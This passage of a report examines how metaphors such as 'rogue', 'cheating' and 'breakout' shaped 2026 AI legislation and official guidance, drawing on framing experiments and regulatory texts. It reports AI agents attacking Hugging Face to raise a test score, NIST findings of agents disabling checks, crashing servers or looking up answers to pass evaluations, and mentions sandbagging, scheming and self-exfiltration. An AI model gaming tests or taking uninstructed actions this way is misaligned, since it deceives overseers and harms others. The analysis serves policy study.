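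The race with China is a real objection to Kokotajlo's plan. It is a much weaker objection to audits or liability, unless these cost enough to slow companies down, and none of the senators quoted estimated the cost. The race also doesn't explain why 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, and a country can lead it with software that games its tests.

The day before the hearing, President Trump responded with a voluntary commitment to safety values. AI executives signed it, and he called it "morally binding".

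### What the wording can take credit for

Members of both parties used the metaphors in letters, speeches and the title of a hearing. Some of the metaphors also served as arguments. The piece about escaping cages went on to call for a kill switch, and Hawley went from the word "product" to liability in a single sentence.

Hawley's "product" is the stronger example of a metaphor's influence. The argument for the Kill Switch Act works without the word "rogue". In a product liability claim, however, "product" is a legal category rather than a metaphor, and there may be no claim without it because the rule applies only to things classified as products.

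But Hawley had proposed treating AI systems as products before any agent attacked Hugging Face. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) describes his AI LEAD Act, introduced with Senator Dick Durbin a year before the hearing, which would "classify AI systems as products". *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office, shows that Durbin, at least, had chatbots and children in mind. Arnold had recommended strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure even earlier, in a 2023 statement to a Senate forum.

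| Proposal | Earlier version of the idea | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Russell's Senate testimony of 2023, citing guidelines of 2018 | Proposed 23 July; Lieu wanted it passed in 2026 |
| Six-member audit bill | Calls for outside testing at the 2023 Senate hearing | Proposed 23 July |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | AI LEAD Act, 2025 | Announced 1 October |

The remedies are older than the incident, and the incident by itself explains most of the timing. Agents had broken into a real company, and one would expect legislators to react to that however anyone described it. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026), Lieu gave the continuing hacks as his reason for hurrying. The new element in Hawley's second liability bill, its coverage of hacking, came from the incident. The hearing can't have produced the bill, since Hawley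 had announced his plans for it the day before.

There is no documented effect of "rogue", "cheating" or "breakout" on the text of any of these bills. The words may still have had a smaller influence, by helping to get members' attention or helping a Democrat and a Republican agree quickly on what the problem was. Parts of the Kill Switch Act may well predate the disclosure, since its revenue thresholds, two levels of fines and duties for three senior officials look like more than two days' work.

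None of the three had become law by mid-October. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, had thought the chance of passing AI safety legislation before the November election might be remote. It isn't clear whether Hawley and Murphy had introduced their bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that they had, while LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to. On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed another bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

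Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks thought existing liability law would work better than new rules. Hawley agreed that companies should pay, but wanted Congress to put that into law. The lawyers Eastland consulted found few precedents on whether the company that built the model or the customer who deployed it pays when an agent goes rogue.

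A court may have to decide part of this before Congress does. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face attack, under the state's computer-access law. The group is seeking an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

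## Whether metaphors change what people want done

The AI bills of 2026 had too many causes for anyone to isolate the influence of a single word. An experiment can isolate it by giving two groups the same facts in different words and asking both what should be done. Psychologists have run many such experiments about crime and have begun to run them about AI.

### A beast or a virus

The best-known example comes from Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*. They gave 485 students at two Californian universities a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half the students read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the others read that it was a virus infecting it. The crime figures were the same in both versions. The students then wrote what Addison should do.

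Two coders sorted the answers without knowing which version each student had read. "Enforcement" covered proposals such as more police and harsher sentences, and "reform" covered better schools, work on poverty and the search for root causes. Among the beast readers, 74% proposed enforcement, compared with 56% of the virus readers. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly 9 to 26 points. Most students in both groups wanted enforcement, as Maas noted.

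Thibodeau and Boroditsky had already asked 28 other people how a city should deal with a real beast or a real virus. These people wanted to hunt down the beast and kill or cage it, and to find out where the virus came from and stop it spreading. The students' answers about crime tended to follow the same pattern, so they seem to have taken the remedy from the metaphor. Only 3% of them named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, and most pointed to the statistics.

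Four online experiments with American adults tested how this worked. Changing one word, so that crime was either "a beast" or "a virus" ravaging Addison, still produced a 17-point gap. There was no gap when people supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor, or when the metaphor came in the last sentence instead of the first. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor works by affecting how people understand what they read next. If they are right, "rogue" should influence readers more in a headline than at the end of an article.

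In two of the experiments, the metaphor shifted answers by 18 to 22 points, while Republicans' answers differed from everyone else's by only about 8.

### The dispute over the replication

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments and found no effect of the metaphor in any of them. They changed the original design in several ways. One group read that crime was "a problem", as a neutral comparison. Some participants read a text without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which suit both a beast and a virus and might have strengthened the original effect. Two of the experiments also asked for people's preferences beforehand.

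Steen and colleagues asked participants to rank five measures against crime. They took this format from Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013). *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* had reported that metaphors had an effect even when people chose from a list. In the largest of the new experiments, with 1,026 Americans, Steen and colleagues counted how many of each person's top two choices were enforcement measures. The average was 1.05 for people who read about crime as a beast, 1.09 for those who read about it as a virus and 1.10 for those who read about it as a problem.

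In their reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) recoded one of the five measures, neighbourhood watch programmes with community outreach, from enforcement to reform. Steen and colleagues had coded it as enforcement, in line with an earlier survey in which people rated it 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), but by 2014 the average rating was 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky then combined part of Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with a new one of their own, and found that 34.0% of beast readers and 29.6% of virus readers put enforcement first. Under the old coding, the virus readers in the same data had appeared to favour enforcement more than the beast readers did.

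A finding that changes direction when one answer is recoded is fragile, even if there is a good reason for the recoding. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's other new experiment is better evidence because it left out the disputed option. In it, 521 people chose between more police patrols and reformed schools, and 61.0% of those who read the beast metaphor chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read the virus metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky report this as statistically significant, using a test of whether more than half of all choices matched the metaphor. A direct comparison of the two groups gives an interval for the difference of about −1 to 16 percentage points, which just includes zero.

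| Experiment | People | Enforcement, beast readers | Enforcement, virus readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, own suggestions | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| 2011, one word changed | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| 2011, choosing what to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| 2011, same choice, metaphor at the end | 172 | 31% | 36% |
| 2014, first choice from five, old coding | 697 | 53% | 55% |
| 2015, patrols or schools | 521 | 61% | 53% |

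The comparison with party politics also changed. In the last experiment, 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats chose patrols, a gap almost three times as large as the gap between the metaphors.

Neither side had enough participants to settle the matter. If about 30% of people choose enforcement and the true difference between groups is five percentage points, an experiment needs about 1,350 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. Steen and colleagues' largest experiment had about 175 people in each group that read the original text with a metaphor, which gave it about a one-in-six chance. The new five-option experiment in the 2015 reply had about a one-in-four chance.

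The two teams also disagree about the neutral version. Thibodeau and Boroditsky object that "problem" isn't neutral, since people said it made crime sound much less serious than "beast" or "virus" did. The objection is reasonable, but without a neutral comparison nobody can tell whether "beast" makes people tougher, "virus" makes them gentler, or both. A test of "rogue" would face the same difficulty. Even "malfunction", which sounds neutral, suggests an accident and a broken part, although in reward hacking the training may have worked exactly as designed.

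### How large the effect is on average

*The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor: A Meta-Analysis* (2002) combined experiments that compared metaphors with literal language. The correlation between using a metaphor and attitude change was 0.07, which means metaphor accounted for about half of one percent of the variation in attitudes. The correlation rose to 0.42, or about 18% of the variation, when a message used a single new metaphor, early on, for a subject the audience already knew. Metaphors for reward hacking such as "rogue" and "genie" don't meet these conditions, because they aren't new and most people don't know what reward hacking is.

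More recent results are similar. Across 91 experiments on political topics between 2000 and 2017, with 34,783 participants, metaphorical versions moved people 0.11 standard deviations further than literal ones. That would turn an even split of opinion into roughly 54 to 46. The average combines two kinds of experiment with rather different results. Some changed only particular words, for example using "battle" and "attack" to describe politics. Others built a whole text around a metaphorical idea, such as an election as a contest of strategy.

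| What the experimenters changed | Average shift, in standard deviations | An even split becomes | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 0.04 | 52 to 48 | 9,800 |
| Either kind, combined | 0.11 | 54 to 46 | 1,300 |
| The idea behind the whole text | 0.22 | 59 to 41 | 320 |

The last column shows how many people an experiment would need in each group to detect the shift four times out of five. Few experiments on wording have close to 9,800 people per group.

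Metaphor may not explain all of the larger figure in the bottom row, because election stories about strategy and policy differ in information as well as imagery. Published work may also exaggerate the effect. The average was 0.13 in journal articles and 0.05 in dissertations, conference papers and similar work, though that difference could be due to chance.

Based on these figures, replacing "rogue" with another word in a news report would probably change very little about what readers want done. Telling the whole story of the Hugging Face attack as a breakout might change more, because the writer would also be choosing which facts to include.

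Framing of any kind seems to have modest effects, according to *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner's analysis of 138 political framing experiments. But experiments could understate the effects of metaphors in politics. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, found that scholars who analyse real political texts tend to study more negative and extreme metaphors than experimenters do. The killer robot from *The Terminator*, for example, is much more extreme than most metaphors experimenters have tested.

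### The metaphors people choose for AI

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and explain their answer. They collected 11,790 usable metaphors between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into 20 groups. The most common groups compared AI to a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). Over the period, the metaphors became warmer and more human-like, with more comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants and fewer to computers.

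A genie, wizard or fortune-teller appeared in 4% of the answers. People who chose the genie mostly meant that AI could do things that seemed magical, not that it took wishes too literally. So "genie" has a third, flattering popular meaning, besides the literal-minded servant and the genie that won't go back in the bottle. Readers may not recognize the warning when a writer uses the word to warn about badly worded goals.

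Few of the common metaphors can describe reward hacking, since things like calculators and libraries don't pursue a score. The closest came from the group that compared AI to animals (2%), in which one person described teaching a dog tricks and rewarding it for doing good things. That comparison includes training and reward, but not the possibility that the owner rewards the wrong trick.

Cheng and colleagues also measured trust in AI. Age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI tools explained 12% of the differences in trust between people. A model that also included their metaphors, and how human, warm and competent these made AI sound, explained 21%. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, while those who called it a thief, a group of only 57, trusted it less. But people chose their own metaphors, so the study can't show that the metaphors changed their trust. Someone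 who has lost illustration work to an image generator, for example, may distrust AI and call it a thief for the same reason.

Experts' language may have moved the other way. Making Science Public's *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* compares metaphors circulating in 2024 with those in the academic literature of 2025, and describes a change from wonder to criticism, from crystal balls and wizards to funhouse mirrors and snake oil. Although the 2025 metaphors come mainly from critical scholars, the comparison is still a reason not to treat the metaphors of people who write about AI as a sample of public opinion.

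### Human-like words and an alarming text

An experiment on AI was more relevant to the dispute over "rogue" and the complaint that human-like language shifts blame from companies to machines. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and kept 815 who passed a reading test. Most read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation about either language models or recommendation systems. One version used human-like language, such as that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", where the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

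Participants answered questions before and after reading. They ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for various harms. They also gave their views on whether people might lose control of AI, whether it would replace human workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society.

The wording made no substantial difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. They could therefore test whether the data supported the absence of an effect, not just report that they hadn't found one. They concluded that human-like wording has at most a small immediate effect on these opinions. They also mention two earlier experiments, on human-like or trust-related descriptions of AI products, that found no overall effect.

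A fifth group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and their views did change substantially. This group was mainly a check that the questions could detect a change. One of the articles compared AI to nuclear weapons, but the articles also made different claims from the neutral texts, so the result can't be attributed to their metaphors. These readers also described AI in more human-like terms afterwards. Being alarmed may lead people to use such language, which would complicate the usual assumption that the language causes the alarm.

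The experiment is evidence against the idea that a verb like "think" makes readers blame the machine. It's weaker evidence about "cheat", "rogue" and "evil", because those words, unlike "think", are accusations. Participants gave all their answers after a single sitting, before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July. Hou and colleagues leave open whether years of exposure might have an effect. Neither they nor Cheng and colleagues asked whether people supported any law.

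### Why a poll can't isolate a word

Polls taken before and after the incidents of 2026 can't fill that gap, because they can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the events. In Steen and colleagues' second experiment, for example, 34% of the 259 participants put an enforcement measure first before reading about crime in Addison, and 58% did afterwards. Among those told that crime was "a beast", the figure rose from 31% to 51%, and a pollster who had interviewed only them might have attributed the rise to the metaphor. But the rise was at least as large among people told that crime was a virus or a problem, and the differences between the groups were no greater than chance would produce.

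Part of that rise may have come from a difference between the questions, since the first was about crime in the largest American cities and the second was about Addison. Political polls have the same weakness when a pollster rewrites a question to mention the latest news.

In an invented example, support for compulsory audits of AI companies rises from 60% in June to 68% in August, in polls of 1,000 people each. The margin of error for the change is about four points, so opinion probably moved. But between the two polls, people learned that AI agents had broken into a real company, heard politicians propose remedies, and saw the words "rogue", "cheating" and "escaped" in whatever mixture their news sources used. Anyone who had seen "rogue" had almost certainly also learned about the attack.

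A pollster could test whether the metaphor changes what people want done by randomly assigning respondents to read either that the agents "went rogue" or that they "attacked another company to get a better test score". Both groups would know what had happened, but the second description adds the motive, so a fair test would state the motive in both versions and change only the metaphor.

### From crime to reward hacking

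None of these experiments compared metaphors for reward hacking, so what they imply for it is a matter of judgement.

Metaphors may have a larger effect on views of reward hacking than on views of crime. Steen and colleagues suggest that a metaphor may matter only when readers need it to understand the subject, and they hardly need one for crime, about which most people already have opinions. Reward hacking is unfamiliar, so a reader might rely almost entirely on the image of a cheat or a fugitive. But the 2002 meta-analysis suggests the opposite, because it found the strongest effects with familiar subjects. A person who doesn't know that a model learns from scores may learn only that something dishonest happened when the model is compared to a cheating student.

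The remedies are also harder to match to the metaphors. People agreed that beasts belong in cages, but in 2026 people used the breakout story to support both a kill switch and a system of testing. An outside audit could appeal both to someone who pictures an exam and to someone who pictures a prison inspection. Researchers who coded it under only one metaphor could face the same dispute that arose over neighbourhood watch, so they would need to ask a separate sample beforehand which remedy goes with which metaphor.

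A suitable experiment would describe one real case, such as the small models that learned to make a puzzle's test return "true" whatever the answer. Four groups could read the same facts, with the model described as a cheat, a rogue, a genie or simply a program. They would then choose between repairing the test, retraining the model, paying for outside checks and giving officials a way to switch the model off. The experiment would need about 5,200 people if the effect matched the average for political metaphors, and nearly 40,000 if changing single words has only the smaller effect in the table.

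Even a clear result about the public might not hold for legislators. The participants in the experiments described here were students and people recruited online, and none of the experimenters set out to recruit legislators or their staff. Legislators also read about an issue many times, hear from lobbyists and often have a bill ready, as Warner did before the Hugging Face attack.

Prior commitments may reduce a metaphor's influence. In the 2011 experiments, 63% of answers from Democrats and independents matched the metaphor they had read, compared with 49% of answers from Republicans, who were already more inclined towards enforcement. Staff members newly assigned to AI policy may be more open to influence, since they have to learn the subject quickly and may well start with a news story. Researchers could test these staff by sending each office one of two versions of the same briefing on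 reward hacking, chosen at random, and asking which remedies they would recommend to their member.

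## What laws and official reports say about reward hacking

If a metaphor has influenced AI policy, it may have left traces in the rules that companies now have to follow, or in the official reports behind them. Officials who test AI models write about "reward hacking" and "cheating", much as engineers do. Legislators in Brussels, Washington and the American states have written about some of the same behaviour using other terms, such as deception, scheming and loss of control, and their laws don't mention genies or King Midas.

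### Government testers and "cheating"

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the federal government. In 2025 it built a tool to search records of its past tests for cheating. NIST's background to that work, *AI models can cheat on evaluations?*, uses "reward hacking" to mean settling on "unintended solutions that provide a high reward". It adds that models may use strategies learned in training when they are tested.

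Writing for CAISI, which is part of NIST, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers built it. A model can cheat in this sense without breaking a rule or knowing that it is doing anything wrong. NIST treats a model's willingness to defy the spirit of its instructions as a separate issue, because cheating makes a test result misleading whatever the model understood. If OpenAI's boat race had been a test, circling in the lagoon would have counted as cheating under this definition, even though nobody had told the boat to finish.

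CAISI found two kinds of cheating. In "solution contamination", the model gets hold of the answer, for example by searching the web for a walkthrough. In "grader gaming", it exploits a fault in the scoring. Agents passed by looking up answers in 0.3% of the records for Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix bugs in real software, they passed by finding a later version of the code in 0.1% of records and by disabling the checks in 0.2%. The highest figure, 4.8%, came from CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where an agent has to exploit a particular security flaw. Some agents instead crashed the server by overloading it, and the grader accepted that.

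These figures are minimums, and even a low rate can distort a result. If an agent appears to solve 20% of the CVE-Bench tasks but 4.8 points of that come from crashed servers, it has solved only about 15%, and nearly a quarter of its passes are invalid.

CAISI also found fault with its own instructions. It had never told the models tested on Cybench not to look up the answers online. It had also run SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other testers ran it without, and learned of the difference only from those testers' published records. Some of the "cheats" therefore broke no stated rule, though the word implies that they did.

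According to NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI now runs coding tests offline and limits internet use in hacking tests to installing software and visiting approved sites. The document also suggests keeping agents away from the files used in scoring and giving AI reviewers the intended solution, which helped them recognise unintended ones.

NIST also rewrote its instructions. The old ones for CVE-Bench warned the model that if it looked up public exploits, "you will fail the interview", which cast the model as a job applicant. The new version drops the interview. The model may inspect the target's source code but may not look up analyses of the flaw, and an attempt that crashes the server fails. NIST explains that the old rules were ambiguous and too broad, since human researchers would also download the source code. It doesn't mention the role-play,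 so this official metaphor was apparently removed in an edit made for other reasons.

None of this guidance is binding. NIST also took public comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft about automated tests in general, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

### "Uninstructed" instead of "rogue"

In October 2026, about two weeks after the Senate's "Rogue AI" hearing, NIST's CAISI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for handling incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. CAISI had by then become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The agencies' *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise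 the limits their operator set, explicitly or implicitly. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it.

This term is better than "rogue" for most purposes. It concerns who gave the order, so people can apply it without judging whether the system was loyal. It also separates two cases that the Senate hearing put under one title. The AI system in the attack on a Mexican water utility was following a criminal's instructions, while nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Because the definition includes implicit limits, it applies even if a company never expressly forbade the attack.

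But the definition leaves out much reward hacking. A chatbot that flatters people for better ratings hasn't necessarily broken through any control, and neither has a coding agent that writes the expected answers into its program. The agencies are concerned with containment, and none of their ten headings is about how developers score models in training. They do recommend that developers expect agents to find and exploit faults in their environment frequently, and build security accordingly, which is close to the lesson of the treasure trap.

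The practices are voluntary, as Johnson (2026) points out in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. The last step is to tell the affected parties, the government and the public. The headlines didn't keep the agencies' careful wording. The title of Parnes's (2026) opinion piece for TechRadar, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, again refers to "rogue AI agents".

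### A malfunction, for want of a better category

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the main scientific review of AI risks. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for it. The report says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and "exploit loopholes in evaluations", so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Its chapter on loss of control calls this "reward hacking".

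The International AI Safety Reports sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and put loss of control under malfunctions. The word "malfunction" fits reward hacking awkwardly, but neither of the other categories is obviously better. The category mainly serves to separate unintended harm from intended harm, and harm from reward hacking is usually unintended.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition, names Norbert Wiener among the early scientists who worried about losing control of machines, but that sentence does not mention the enchanted broom. The report also defines "goal misgeneralisation", in which a system follows the right objective in training and then applies it in unintended ways elsewhere. This differs from reward hacking because the objective itself was sound.

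The 2026 edition lists Stuart Russell, who popularised the Midas comparison, as a senior adviser, and Matthijs Maas, who studies AI metaphors, as an informal reviewer. Its list of key developments mentions loopholes but not Midas. Russell's ideas may still have influenced the report, but his role is weak evidence that they did, since he was one of more than a hundred experts and several of them study the same problem. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it creates no duties to compare with those in the laws.

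### The European code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires these companies to test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in final form in July 2025, offers one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, doesn't mention reward hacking or cheating. The nearest term is "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing badly on a test, perhaps so that people will think the model is harmless. Reward hacking instead produces scores that are too high. The chapter is mainly concerned with dangerous abilities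 that a company might fail to notice, so it has more reason to address scores that are too low.

The code covers inflated scores less directly. Companies that sign it must keep test questions out of the training data and explain how they scored each test. They must also give the EU's AI Office at least five randomly chosen samples of what the model did in each test, and the office can ask for more. An official who reads those samples could notice a model that edits its test, but five may be too few, because if the model cheats in 5% of runs, five samples will include a cheating run only about 23% of the time.

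Signatories must also state the principles that a model should follow and how it should rank them when they conflict, which is roughly what OpenAI's Model Spec does. They must assign responsibility for risk to named levels of the organisation, for example by having a board committee for oversight and a risk officer who doesn't also run research or products. The Midas and genie stories include nobody responsible for overseeing risk.

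A company must report an incident within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack eight days after the attack ended. Depending on when it learned of its agents' role, a five-day limit might have made it report sooner, though only to officials. The company would then have to investigate the root cause, including the factors that led to the model's outputs. If training had rewarded the behaviour, a serious investigation should reveal it.

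Another passage requires companies to describe the limits of their safety measures, and gives the example of training on bad behaviour in a way that makes future instances harder to identify. A similar failure happened a year later, when Google penalised a small model for taking shortcuts and accidentally taught it to stop mentioning them.

The chapter does use some figurative language. Its definition of "insider threats" covers hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems", so it treats models that copy themselves out of a company as rogue employees, alongside spies and disgruntled staff. The remedies sensibly differ, with background checks for the people and sealed environments for the models. Sealing the environment would make sense even if nobody had compared a model to an employee, so the comparison organises the rules but isn't needed to justify them.

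The code also lists "lawlessness" among the tendencies that may create risk, and defines it as acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in the same position would have. Paul Ohm made a similar comparison before the Senate when he replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee".

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's power to demand information, inspect models and order recalls was due to start on 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act.

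### What the drafters changed

An earlier version of the code, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, also lists worrying tendencies in models, but reward hacking isn't among them. The draft dates from 19 December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It puts several entries in quotation marks, including "deceive", "hallucinate", "power-seeking" and "colluding", presumably to show that the words aren't meant quite literally.

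The final version removes the quotation marks from "deceive" and defines "deception" as behaviour that systematically produces "false beliefs in others". This definition doesn't require the model to intend anything. The other three words keep their quotation marks and are not defined. The drafters seem to have replaced figurative language with a definition only where companies would have to test for the behaviour.

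A heading also changed, from "loss of human oversight" to "loss of control", which is closer to the language of stories about escapes and rebellions. Those stories may not be the reason for the change, because the drafters named other sources. In the second draft, they treated recognition in major international documents as a reason to include a risk, and gave as one example the interim version of Bengio's report, in which scientists discussed such risks. In their note on that part of the draft, they explain that they added these criteria and clarified that a capability isn't a risk in itself, but they don't mention the choice of words.

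Nearly a thousand participants commented on the code, and some had other theories about where its ideas came from. In *EU AI Act*, its response to the first draft, Hugging Face objected to an "over-representation of remote and speculative risks" that followed the definitions of some large developers. Hugging Face has a commercial interest here, since its website distributes models by many smaller developers. The 2026 attack on its own systems makes some of those risks look less remote, but it doesn't refute the complaint about who gets to define risk. The complaint also points to a rival explanation for the code's ideas, in which the drafters took their categories from companies' own safety policies and no metaphor was involved.

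### Deception in California, scheming in the Senate

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. The law doesn't mention reward hacking. Its closest provision covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. The developer must report this only if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The other kinds of incident involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophe that has already begun. A developer therefore might not have to report a model that games its tests, even if it does so for a year.

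SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk partly by reference to human crimes. The definition includes a model that acts without meaningful supervision in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it. This lets legislators use familiar offences without deciding whether a machine can intend to commit one.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version treated a model's autonomous behaviour "other than at the request of a user" as a possible safety incident, which resembles the phrase federal agencies later used about uninstructed actions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report safety incidents. The text changed a great deal between passage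 and signature, probably so that the two large states would have matching rules.

Senator Josh Hawley introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on 29 September 2025. The bill defines "scheming behavior" as behaviour by an AI system to deceive the people who design or operate it. Like "cheat" and "rogue", "schemer" describes a dishonest person, but AI researchers were already using "scheming" as a technical term.

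Under the bill, the Department of Energy would test advanced models, partly in secret, and developers could not release a model without taking part. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to develop options for controlling superintelligence, up to nationalisation. Another clause matters more for reward hacking because it would let officials demand a model's training data and "detailed information regarding the training", so they could ask which behaviour had earned reward. But an official who has read only about AI as a schemer may not think to ask this.

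The bill, which Richard Blumenthal later promoted in his letter to OpenAI, went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

### Examining the exam but not the training

The table compares the voluntary and mandatory duties these texts would create. "Tests only" means the text covers how people grade a finished model but not how they reward it in training.

| Text and its nearest wording | Status | Stating goals | Checking graders | Detecting concealment | Reporting incidents | Assigning responsibility |
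|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code: "sandbagging" | Voluntary route to comply with a binding law | Yes | Tests only | Yes | Yes | By role |
| SB 53: "deceptive techniques" | In force | No | No | Partly | Yes | Company |
| RAISE Act, as amended: close to SB 53 | Due in January 2027 | No | No | Partly | Yes | Company |
| S. 2938: "scheming behavior" | Introduced, not passed | No | No | Yes | No | Company |
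| CAISI's 2025 guidance: "reward hacking" | Voluntary | Task rules | Tests only | Yes | No | No |
| NIST, NSA and CISA: "uninstructed actions" | Voluntary | Task rules | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |

None of these laws or reports requires a developer to check whether its training rewards gaming. In the worked example at the start, an honest exam after the last round would have revealed the damage, but too late to prevent it.

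The gap has a practical explanation, since regulators usually examine what a company is about to release, and a training run may involve millions of scored attempts that nobody outside the company could review. But the code already calls for random samples from each test, and random sampling could work for training too. A company could, for example, check 500 randomly chosen top-scoring attempts and report how many had exploited the grader. If 1% of all top-scoring attempts did so, a sample of that size would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one, though human reviewers would still have to recognise it.

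The laws cover concealment and incidents more fully. Stories about AI as a cheat, a schemer or a rogue make these problems vivid, so the pattern is consistent with those stories having influenced legislators. But one would expect the same pattern without them, because an incident has a date and a victim, which makes it much easier to write a rule about than a flawed reward.

### How researchers code a text for metaphors

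Searching for words is the simplest way to find metaphors, but it is unreliable. A search for "cheat" in CAISI's guidance would turn up the "cheat sheets" that agents may legitimately consult online. The same search would miss "insider threats" in the European code, a much fuller comparison of models to dishonest people. S. 2938 refers to "jailbreaking", the standard term for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Few people who use the term think of a prison, so counting it as an escape metaphor is a matter of judgement.

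Researchers therefore read the passages. In critical metaphor analysis, a common approach to political language, they identify the metaphors in a text, interpret what each pattern supports or undermines, and try to explain why the speaker used it. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) objects that researchers often invent new categories for every study, which makes their results subjective and hard to compare. The word "frame" also has several competing definitions.

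Stone proposes a standard list of 49 frames for debates about AI policy. The list comes from sorting 685 metaphors in an existing database into themes and checking the themes against 82 earlier studies. With a shared list, researchers could compare one person's count for California with another's for Brussels and see which frames are absent. Readers could still disagree about whether something is a metaphor.

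To measure such agreement, researchers have two people code the same passages separately. Suppose each marks 10 passages out of 100 as metaphorical, but only 6 of them are the same. The two coders agree on those 6 and on 86 others that neither marked, or 92% of the total, which sounds excellent. But metaphors are rare in this sample, so coders who marked 10% of the passages at random would agree 82% of the time. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, asks how much of the remaining distance they covered:

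(0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56.

That is only moderate agreement, and legal texts, where metaphors are sparse, are especially likely to produce it.

Even perfect coding would show only that a text contains a frame. Stone is confident that well-chosen metaphors persuade people and cites Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2013 experiments among the evidence, but Steen and colleagues failed to reproduce those results. Stone does warn against borrowing experiments from other fields to make claims about a text sound more scientific than they are.

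A frame's absence from a law is also weak evidence that it didn't influence lawmakers. Drafters have good reason to remove figures of speech, because a court may have to decide what each word covers, and a defence lawyer could easily dispute the meaning of "rogue". A legislator could be moved by a story about an escaped machine and still vote for a clause on "loss of control". Earlier drafts help, as they do with "deceive", but they seldom show what their writers had in mind.

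### Officials who questioned their own words

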